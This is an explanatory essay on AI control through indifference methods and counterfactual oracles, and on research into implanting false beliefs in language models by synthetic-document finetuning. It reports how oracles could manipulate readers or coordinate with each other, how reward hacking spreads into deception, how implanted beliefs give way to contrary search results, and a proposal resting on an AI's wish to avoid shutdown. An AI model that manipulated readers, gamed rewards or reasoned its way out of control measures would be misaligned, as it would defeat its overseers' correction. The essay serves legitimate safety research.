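The AI knew in advance that it would almost certainly have to reverse its plans, but it didn't prepare because, if its actions matter, its original plans are almost certainly right. If a miracle has probability ε, the worlds in which its original plans turn out to be right have a total probability of almost ε, and its actions matter in all of them. The worlds in which it reverses its plans and its actions still matter have a total probability of only ε × 2^−100.

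Armstrong also described a version without a wire. A program calculates the probability the AI assigns to each of the 2^100 possible codes and sends the code with the lowest probability, or the first in order if several tie. Giving a code extra probability would make it less likely to be sent, so the AI should consider all the codes equally likely. The designers know that the program will then send the first code, 100 zeros. Armstrong trusted the wire more, because the AI might find a way around the computational restrictions or fail to spread its probability exactly evenly.

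### Why the probability of the miracle cancels out

Let X be the miracle, and let u(a | X) be the expected utility of action a if X happens. The expected utility of a is then

P(not X) × C + P(X) × u(a | X).

The first term is the same for every action, provided the agent can't affect P(X). The second term multiplies every action's u(a | X) by the same number. The difference between two actions a and b is therefore

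P(X) × [u(a | X) − u(b | X)],

and for any positive P(X), the better action is the one that would be better if X were certain. Suppose P(X) is 10^−30, C is 0, and two actions are worth 10 and 3 given the miracle. Their expected utilities are 10^−29 and 3 × 10^−30, and the agent picks the first.

If P(X) = 0, every action is worth exactly C, so the agent might do anything. This design therefore fails if a prior of zero is planted on X. It works only for an agent that follows Cromwell's rule and gives even miracles a nonzero probability.

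The value of C doesn't matter in theory, but it can in a real program. If C is 1, ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds both 1 + 10^−29 and 1 + 3 × 10^−30 to 1, and the actions tie again. Designers should set C to 0 or have the program calculate u(a | X) directly.

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove the same result for agents that take a series of actions. They call an event unriggable if nothing the agent does can change its probability. An agent whose reward is constant whenever an unriggable event Z happens behaves exactly like one that believes Z is impossible. For example, an agent that is sure a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that, if the coin lands heads, gets the same reward whatever it did, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward.

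The main example is a robot at a concert venue that hands out wristbands to adults and later serves drinks. Half the customers are adults, and a customer's looks indicate age correctly two thirds of the time. The robot gains a reward of 1 for serving a drink to somebody with a wristband and loses 1 if it asks for identification. A human checks a random 1% of the customers it hasn't asked, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it. With these rewards, the robot gives everybody a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. This earns it an average of 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 for judging by looks.

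The designers can fix this by making all the robot's rewards zero unless a human checks the customer. If a customer looks adult, a wristband is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Withholding it is worth 0, because if the customer is an adult, the drink only makes up for the fine. If the customer looks underage, a wristband is worth −1/3. The robot therefore decides by how the customer looks, although it knows that humans check hardly anyone. It must never be able to tell for certain that a customer has not been checked, because all its actions would then be worth 0.

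### How much leakage the design tolerates

The derivation assumes that utility in the ordinary worlds is perfectly constant. If it varies slightly with what the agent does, this leak competes with the stakes in the miracle worlds, which count for very little because miracles are so improbable. The leak wins if

P(not X) × (variation in ordinary worlds) > P(X) × (stakes given X).

With stakes of 1,000 units, the largest variation the design can tolerate is:

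| P(X) | Largest tolerable variation, in units |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 10 |
| One in a million | About 0.001 |
| 10^−30 | About 10^−27 |

Suppose a designer adds a bonus of a millionth of a unit for saving battery power and forgets to cancel it in the ordinary worlds. At a probability of 10^−30, the bonus outweighs the stakes by a factor of 10^21, so the agent spends its effort on saving power. Designers who train a neural network to represent the utility function will almost certainly leave more than a millionth of a unit uncancelled.

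The problem gets worse once ON arrives. A miracle would have produced that exact code with a probability of only about 10^−30, so conditioning on the code lowers P(X) from 10^−30 to about 10^−60. The leak must now be smaller than 10^−57 for the agent to keep acting as if the miracle were certain.

A second leak appears if the agent can influence P(X). With C at 0 and positive utility in the miracle worlds, raising P(X) from 10^−30 to 10^−29 would multiply the agent's expected utility by ten, so it would put its effort into causing miracles. Designers could choose C so that the agent expects the same utility with or without X, but *Utility vs Probability* explains that this requires the agent's own probability estimates. The balance can also fail later. If X depends on a coin toss and somebody the agent dislikes bets on heads, the agent will no longer be indifferent to how the coin lands.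 This is why the shutdown designs need complicated correcting terms.

### Two versions for the restricted room

The designers of the room robot could make its utility constant in every world where the room is harmless. The robot would still learn the truth at the usual average of 1.2 bits per report, but it would stay out. If the utility in those worlds instead varies by a millionth of a unit, and the stakes are 1,000 units, that variation determines the robot's choice once the probability of a deadly room drops below one in a billion. Starting from even odds, this takes about 25 reports, and the robot then goes in if doing so saves a little power. Making the variation a million times smaller adds only about 17 reports, just as making a planted prior a million times smaller did. Even if the utility is exactly constant, once the robot sees another robot come out intact and has no doubt about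 it, the probability of a deadly room becomes zero, and entering and staying out have equal expected utility.

To use a miracle, the designers need a room they can switch between deadly and harmless. Suppose the room contains a crusher that stays off only if a 100-digit code reaches it down a noisy wire. The designers send the code, so the room is harmless, but the robot acts as if random digits had arrived and the crusher were on. The robot still responds to evidence within the miracle worlds. It starts 100 bits short of even odds that the crusher is off, and after about 83 reports it acts as if the odds were even. If it sees with certainty that a robot is intact, it immediately acts as if the room were harmless.

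This robot behaves like one with a planted prior of about 10^−30, as long as the leak is small enough. But its probabilities are accurate, so designers who can read them can see what it actually expects.

### An oracle that acts as if nobody will read its message

Armstrong had oracles in mind for these methods. An oracle only answers questions, but it may choose an answer for its effect on the reader. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle that aims to be right may phrase its answer to make the answer come true. But people who ask about future risks want a warning that helps them prevent what it predicts.

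*An oracle standard trick* recommends sending an oracle's output by default through a channel where a miracle could destroy the message, and giving the oracle a utility that varies only if that happens. The oracle then has no reason to manipulate a reader, because nobody reads the message in the worlds where its utility varies.

To keep the oracle's answers useful, the designers should ensure that its probabilities for events before the message stay almost the same when it considers only the worlds where nobody reads the answer. Its probabilities for later events can change, since the future may well be different in those worlds.

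Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a fire has emptied the building, leaving nobody to read the oracle's message, and a separate 1% chance that a random device erases the message. An oracle that considers every world where the message goes unread will act as if the probability of a fire were 0.001 / 0.011, or about 9%. An oracle that considers only the worlds where the device erases the message will act as if it were still 0.1%. The designers should therefore make the utility depend on whether the device erases the message, not on whether anyone reads it.

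Armstrong calls such a device a scrambling point, a break in the usual chain of cause and effect. The agent that couldn't believe in Kennedy's assassination eventually found one, a miracle that connected its false past to the same future everybody else expected. The oracle needs the reverse, one past that can lead to two futures. Designers can build a scrambling point from a noisy wire, a quantum event or a chaotic process. It fails if the oracle can work out, despite the apparent randomness, that an erasure would require a different past. The probability of erasure must be the same in every past that the oracle considers realistic.

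Once somebody has read the message, the oracle, like the Kennedy agent, has to act as if something that happened had not. The designers can avoid this by resetting the oracle after every message. The problem is harder to avoid for agents that must keep working for years.

### Living in one world and acting for another

Daniel Dewey suggested a different way to separate behaviour from belief in Armstrong's AI, which behaves well if the US president has died on a 1 April. The AI would keep a full collection of models of the world and update them normally. Just before making a prediction, it would alter each model to include the president's death. This was the fourth of six fixes that Armstrong rejected.

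This can be a tiny change to the stored data that hugely changes the world they describe. In Armstrong's example, the president's death would have led to nuclear war, so the AI collects accurate information about a peaceful world and uses it to act as if it were in a nuclear wasteland. When it hears at a flower show that roses grow badly in southern Quebec, it concludes that it should write to the Third God-Emperor of America, who doesn't exist, and advise him to give up the Quebec Anglican Protectorate for misreporting its harvests. In Paris, it sees an intact barracks and starts digging beneath imaginary rubble for the remains.

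A robot that used Dewey's method might learn that the room is harmless, replace that belief with "the room is deadly" whenever it made a plan, and order a replacement for a colleague standing next to it. Armstrong's wire avoids this because the miracle world and the real one share a past. When the real signal gets through, the only remaining miracle world also looks exactly like the real one, so what the AI learns in reality is still useful there. The president's death is too public for Armstrong's method, since no small random event on a wire could separate a world where it happened from one where it didn't.

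### Erasing some messages for real

A later design replaces the miracle with an event that sometimes happens. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a counterfactual oracle, which can receive a reward only when nobody reads its output. A separate mechanism occasionally erases the answer before anybody sees it, and the designers later score the erased answer against what happened. The oracle doesn't know in advance which answers the mechanism will erase, so it always gives its best prediction of what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

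*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this by drawing the actual world beside the one in which nobody reads the oracle's answer. Nothing in the actual world affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

By the derivation above, any positive probability of erasure is enough for a perfect maximiser, but a designer also has to consider leaks and training. If the mechanism erases 1% of answers, the design tolerates a leak of about 1% of the stakes, and collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. At one in a million, users would hardly notice the erasures, but collecting the same number of scores would take a billion questions. At 10^−30, the oracle would never get feedback. A rate of around 1% therefore seems reasonable if the oracle has to learn from its results, and a new oracle may need a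 higher one. Users must also not repeat the question after an erasure, because reading the second answer could affect the outcome that the designers use to score the first.

This makes the method look similar to ordinary machine learning. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) makes the comparison in its title, where an erasure corresponds to choosing an episode for training. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* similarly proposes labelling a random fraction of cases, chosen only after the system has made its decision. A commenter under Dai's post warned that training may not produce a model that assumes the current episode is a training episode and tries to do well only in that episode. A model that tried to do well in later episodes too could have a reason to manipulate its readers. A related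 argument in the discussion relied on a theoretical learning algorithm, but the commenter who made it later decided that it doesn't seem to apply to common practical algorithms.

Several oracles can also undermine each other. Suppose two oracles each have a separate mechanism that erases 1% of their answers. When one oracle's answer is erased, people still read the other's answer 99% of the time. Each oracle could therefore learn from a world that the other influences, and both could end up making manipulative predictions. A commenter who raised this problem noted that the owners would have to coordinate to use the same random numbers, so that their mechanisms erase answers at the same time.

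*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle whose erasures happen only in the model it uses for planning. Users then get every answer, and the designers don't need a real event with a positive probability. But no real erasure ever provides a result to check the model against.

### Objections and Armstrong's answers

Readers of *an oracle standard trick* objected mainly to the gap between what the oracle believes and what it does. Armstrong suggested that if an oracle's score depends on a reader's reaction, designers could isolate the first reader and have the oracle act as if a nuclear bomb would go off before that person could talk to anyone. One commenter worried that an incorrect belief about a bomb would make other answers less accurate. Armstrong correctly replied that the oracle has no incorrect beliefs, but it still chooses its answers for worlds where the bomb goes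 off, so the worry remains wherever the bomb would change which answer scores best.

Another commenter argued that the more useful an oracle has been, the worse its predictions will become. If companies and armies rely on its answers, a world in which an answer goes missing may contain a market panic or an enemy attack, and the oracle will predict that world. Accurate beliefs don't help, because the oracle is designed to predict the world in which its answer goes unread. Designers can limit the damage by erasing only single, unimportant answers and never the whole service.

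A third commenter thought that an agent that believes one thing and acts on another would be fragile, and might do nothing. Another pointed out that people often behave this way, as when Christians who expect eternal bliss still try to avoid dying. Armstrong answered that he puts the "as if" into the AI's values and leaves its decision procedure alone. He expected a self-improving AI to be much more likely to keep its values than to keep an odd decision procedure. Several commenters also saw silence as a good way for an oracle to fail, since the alternative might be manipulation.

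Another question was whether, with repeated use, an oracle might conclude that somebody is reading the messages of an identical oracle elsewhere and start cooperating with that oracle without any contact between them. Armstrong pointed to a separate proposal for blocking such cooperation.

A commenter on the miracle proposal raised the most serious objection, which is that the modified AI would give up anything in worlds without a miracle to gain something in worlds with one. Another commenter replied that the method only shows what an AI would do under a false belief, and that a modified AI is no more likely to escape than the original. This reply doesn't answer the objection if designers let the modified AI act in the real world, which is almost certainly a world without a miracle.

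As with the bets on the shutdown button, accurate beliefs don't protect the owners' money. If somebody offers the agent one cent for a promise to pay $1 million unless a miracle has happened, it accepts. It knows that it will almost certainly have to pay, but it only cares about the worlds where the miracle has happened, and there it keeps the cent and pays nothing. A robot that can sign contracts has many more chances to make such promises than an oracle that only answers questions.

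## Testing whether a belief implanted in a language model survives evidence

A language model uses billions of numerical weights to calculate a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. It has no table of possible worlds and no prior for D that designers could edit. Designers can train the model until it hardly ever says that a room is harmless, but they can't make that answer impossible, because the last step of the calculation normally gives every candidate a positive probability. An implanted belief therefore resembles, at best, a very small P(D) rather than a P(D) of zero.

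Even this resemblance is loose. A model might write "the room is harmless" in a story or while playing a role, so its probability of writing the sentence is not its probability that the sentence is true. Its answer can also depend on the wording of the question. Training differs from conditioning because it adjusts the weights in small steps to make the training text more probable, without checking whether the text is true. The nearest equivalent to the robot receiving a report is a model reading something in its context (the prompt and the conversation so far), because this can change its answers without changing its weights. In this section, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true.

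### Training on documents from an invented world

Synthetic-document finetuning (SDF) means training an existing model further on machine-written documents that all take a false claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to convince a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, among other things. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting evidence and consequences.
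2. Have a language model list the kinds of document that such a world would contain, think of specific examples, write them and revise them.
3. Put a short marker at the start of each of the 40,000 documents, and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. Train a chat model to predict all this text except the markers.

The markers and web pages are there because a model trained on the documents alone tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. Each set of documents contains about 20 million tokens (word fragments) and costs about $80 to generate.

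Varied documents matter most for claims that are hard to believe. When Slocum and colleagues repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, the more plausible claims held up about as well, but the model's agreement with one obviously false claim fell from 80% to 50%.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a smaller version that used about 4,600 documents per belief and no markers or web pages. A search of all the models' outputs found no clear cases of doubt about the implanted beliefs.

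### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. They compared SDF with two methods that take less compute, prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and used the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit to change the weights that link a subject to a fact about it.

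They first tested whether the model used the claim without being asked about it. They asked the model with the false belief about hot ovens to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in a bakery kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models usually applied the false claim in these tasks after prompting or SDF, but not after mechanistic editing. A false belief about gravity even affected one model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

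Next, they challenged the belief by telling the model that somebody had just trained it on something false and asking it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Beliefs from SDF mostly survived, except for the most absurd ones, while beliefs from prompting often collapsed. One false claim was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022. When told to say what it really believed, the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment. The SDF model still said the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

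Extra thinking time made little difference. Slocum and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, up to about 1,200 tokens to examine its beliefs critically. The model changed sides partway through in at most 10% of cases. They suggest that developers may not have trained models to use this time to question their beliefs, so a later model might do better.

Finally, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. Ordinary probes classified most claims implanted by prompting or SDF as true, and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted at once. The researchers trained probes to pick out the implanted falsehoods, then tested them on a topic left out of their training. The probes identified most of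 the falsehoods. The exceptions were SDF claims about recent events, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

A probe that can pick out an implanted claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The probe may be detecting traces of the synthetic documents' wording, which expressed surprise more often than ordinary web pages do. Passing the tests doesn't prove belief either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that, after SDF, researchers still have to find out what the model believes, using much the same methods as for any other model. The model might be playing a role, or might believe the claim only in some contexts.

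Slocum and colleagues observed the second problem. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when they asked it to criticise a text that stated it. The Bayesian robot couldn't do this, because it uses the same P(D) to plan a route and to answer a question.

### Why plausible falsehoods hold better

The 24 claims ranged from plausible to absurd:

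| Kind of claim | Example | How well SDF implants it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Well, and the stricter probes miss it |
| Earlier event | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Well, and the stricter probes miss three claims in five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Well, but the stricter probes usually detect it |
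| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often fails when challenged |

To measure plausibility, Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the log probability of the false answer. On most tests, this log probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in how well synthetic document finetuning (SDF) worked. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, were much less predictive.

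Something similar would happen to a Bayesian agent. If the documents added the same amount to the log odds of every claim, a claim that started 20 bits behind another would finish 20 bits behind it. An absurd claim also conflicts with more of what the model already knows, and the model needs another explanation for each conflicting fact. The AI that wrongly believed in the president's death had to explain why Paris was intact. A model that believes in inverse-cube gravity has to explain planetary orbits and the length of the year. A false result for one vote in Kansas, however, conflicts with little beyond news reports of the vote. The invented world in the first step of SDF helps by supplying some of these explanations in advance.

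However, a model that runs out of explanations can go back to the truth, which is impossible for a robot with a zero prior for D. Models also don't have to assign a lower probability to a bad explanation, as a Bayesian agent would. When Slocum and colleagues pointed out contradictions, their SDF models often replied that the matter required a "nuanced understanding" and kept asserting the claim.

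The models also learned from documents that a Bayesian reader would have ignored. In one experiment, every training document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. A longer version of the notice identified the false parts. These notices weakened only the most absurd beliefs. SDF failed completely only when the researchers trained the model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that the claim was true. They think this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

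If a language model controlled the robot outside the restricted room, the belief that this room destroys robots would probably be easy to implant, because it contradicts nothing the model has read, unless the room is well known. It would be much harder to convince the model that all rooms destroy robots.

### Contrary evidence in the context

SDF beliefs withstand arguments much better than they withstand documents. In another test, Slocum and colleagues wrote the beginning of a response in which the model searched the web and received a detailed account of the truth. This greatly reduced belief in the implanted claims. The same account had less effect when a user presented it, and the least effect when it was in the instructions at the start of the conversation.

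They then gave the original model a search result supporting the false claim. For most kinds of claim, it adopted the falsehood about as readily as the SDF models had returned to the truth. These models seem to accept detailed search results in general, so the first experiment doesn't show that implanted beliefs are especially weak, but the result still matters to anyone who relies on one. In Bayesian terms, the model gives a search result a much larger likelihood ratio than a debater's objections. The room robot might keep its belief through an afternoon of argument with a technician, then abandon it after reading the maintenance log and enter the room. Slocum and colleagues advise developers who deploy such models to keep detailed contrary evidence away from them, especially if the models work as autonomous agents.

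Beliefs that start in the prompt are easier to dislodge. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted one model that would believe any claim they put in a marked part of its instructions, to avoid training a new model for each claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, each preceded by the claim it supported, and then tested it on new claims. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that it came from the instructions. The original model did this in 9% of answers to simple questions, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

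In a test of resistance, a user first asked the model whether it was sure, then said that authoritative sources disagreed. The model kept its belief more often than an ordinary prompted model, but less often than models trained by SDF on that single claim. Sutradhar and Roger tried to strengthen the effect by rewarding the model for not naming the instructions as its source. This raised its scores, but they warn that it makes the scores less trustworthy, because the training rewarded nearly what the tests measure.

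They also found that implanting a single belief by SDF can damage a model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones. They asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Models trained on one false claim lost much of this ability, while the model trained to take claims from its instructions kept most of it. A designer who plants one false belief about a room may therefore also change unrelated beliefs.

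### Fitting Bayesian log odds to a language model

None of these experiments gives a formula, like the lifetime formula, for predicting how many pieces of evidence it takes to overturn a language model's belief. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, though they studied personas rather than implanted facts. They asked the model whether it would say a particular statement, such as one expressing the view that life has no meaning. They gave it up to 128 in-context examples of answers that fit the persona, then measured the probability that its next answer would fit too.

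They also steered the model, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it runs. The pattern was the average difference between the model's activity on examples that fit the persona and on examples that don't. They fitted the results with one equation:

log odds on the persona = b + a × m + γ × N^(1 − α).

Here b is the model's starting log odds, m is the strength of the steering and N is the number of examples. Fitting the equation to the data gives a, the effect of each unit of steering; γ, the weight of the evidence; and α, which makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The steering term acts like a change to the prior because it adds the same amount to the log odds whatever examples the model has seen.

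The equation predicted the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B well. At steering strengths left out of the fitting, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's real probabilities. The number of examples needed to reach even odds is

N = (−(b + a × m) / γ)^(1 / (1 − α)),

and these predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed crossover points.

If α is zero, every example counts equally and this becomes the lifetime formula, with γ in place of the KL divergence. If α is above zero, lowering the prior lengthens the belief's lifetime more than it would in a Bayesian robot. Suppose α is 0.5 and γ is 1.2 bits. (These values are invented, and the arithmetic comes from no source.) A belief that starts at odds of one in a million then takes about 276 examples to reach even odds, compared with 17 if every example counted equally. Squaring ε, so that the belief starts at one in a trillion,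 quadruples the number to about 1,100. The same change would only double the lifetime in the robot.

As with the robot, the probability changes slowly at first and then very quickly. But the straight-line relationship held only for moderate steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

A good fit to average behaviour doesn't show that the model calculates posteriors internally. It also doesn't show how long an SDF belief would last, because a search result and an example answer are different kinds of evidence. To find out, designers could give an SDF model one contrary report, then two, then four, and fit the same equation to its answers. The reports would have to resemble the evidence the model will encounter in use, since Slocum and colleagues found that a document's source matters a great deal.

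### What happens in later training

Developers often train a model again after implanting a belief. A Bayesian agent would treat this training as more evidence and interpret it in light of what it already believed. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether language models do the same.

Jose and Stastny's experiment used reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by cheating. Models that learn to cheat in training can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by deceiving people. Developers can largely prevent this by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable there. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether an implanted belief would protect the model in the same way.

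The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model seemed to adopt this belief. It described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debate and judged its own cheating more leniently than the original model did. The researchers then rewarded it for passing coding tests that contained errors, and it learned to cheat.

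The model behaved worse outside the tasks it cheated on when it started with the implanted belief. Four runs with the belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without it. When the researchers instead put the same reassurance in the model's instructions during training, it cheated just as much but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat.

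A second experiment suggests a reason. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 19,000 documents that associated reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a link the original model didn't make. After this model learned to cheat, it did judge actions by their consequences more often when answering ethical questions. SDF could therefore create a new association that shaped later learning, but it couldn't break the old one between cheating and bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny think the documents may even have strengthened the old association. They tested only one model and one training environment, and 200 million tokens of documents is tiny compared with a model's original training text, so using more documents might work.

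This is a more serious failure of the analogy than inconsistent answers, because a Bayesian agent's beliefs determine what it learns next, whereas this model's stated belief did not control what it learned from cheating. The experiment doesn't measure how quickly an implanted belief fades, but Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained models on documents meant to improve their behaviour and found that the benefits often disappeared after further training. Designers who implant a belief should therefore repeat their tests after every later round of training, and test what the model does as well as what it says about the belief.

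### Proposals to delude AI for safety

Some researchers have suggested using such beliefs for control. In a short talk, *Deluding AIs*, Evans (2025) proposed making AI systems safer by giving them false information, for example about how to build weapons. He called his discussion very speculative and had doubts about the idea. Deceiving a model might be unethical, all the consequences of a delusion are hard to predict, and the model might reason its way out of it.

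Evans described two ways it could do so. It might notice that the false claim contradicts other things it has learned, or it might recognise that some of its training data comes from a dubious source. He thought that if this took a lot of written reasoning, the model's developers could see the doubts forming and intervene, but if it took little or none, the model would probably never adopt the delusion.

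Later experiments partly answer this question. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining SDF before implanting beliefs in them, and the beliefs were no weaker. Larger models also believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. But the most capable models tested were from the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025, and search results weakened beliefs without the model having to work anything out. Jose and Stastny's results suggest that Evans's worry about unpredictability is well founded.

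Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes a worldview for AI called Simulation Theology. An AI would believe that the world is a simulation built to train humans, and that whoever runs the simulation might shut it down if the AI harmed them. The AI would then protect people to protect itself, even when nobody was watching. Habdank bases this partly on research linking religious belief to less antisocial behaviour in people with psychopathic traits. The February 2026 preprint presents the idea as a hypothesis and proposes ways to test whether it reduces deception, but its abstract reports no results.

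Habdank's idea resembles Dietz's endless stack of simulators, but Habdank's simulators intervene when events threaten their purpose, so the AI can check whether they exist. Every war or epidemic that passes without an intervention is some evidence that they don't, unless the AI also believes that they tolerate harm on that scale. If it does believe that, it has less reason to fear them.

The worldview also works only on an AI that wants to keep existing, just as the planted belief about the room works only on a robot that would mind being destroyed. The worldview is much larger than anything Slocum and colleagues implanted. They studied isolated facts and list connected systems of belief as something they did not test.
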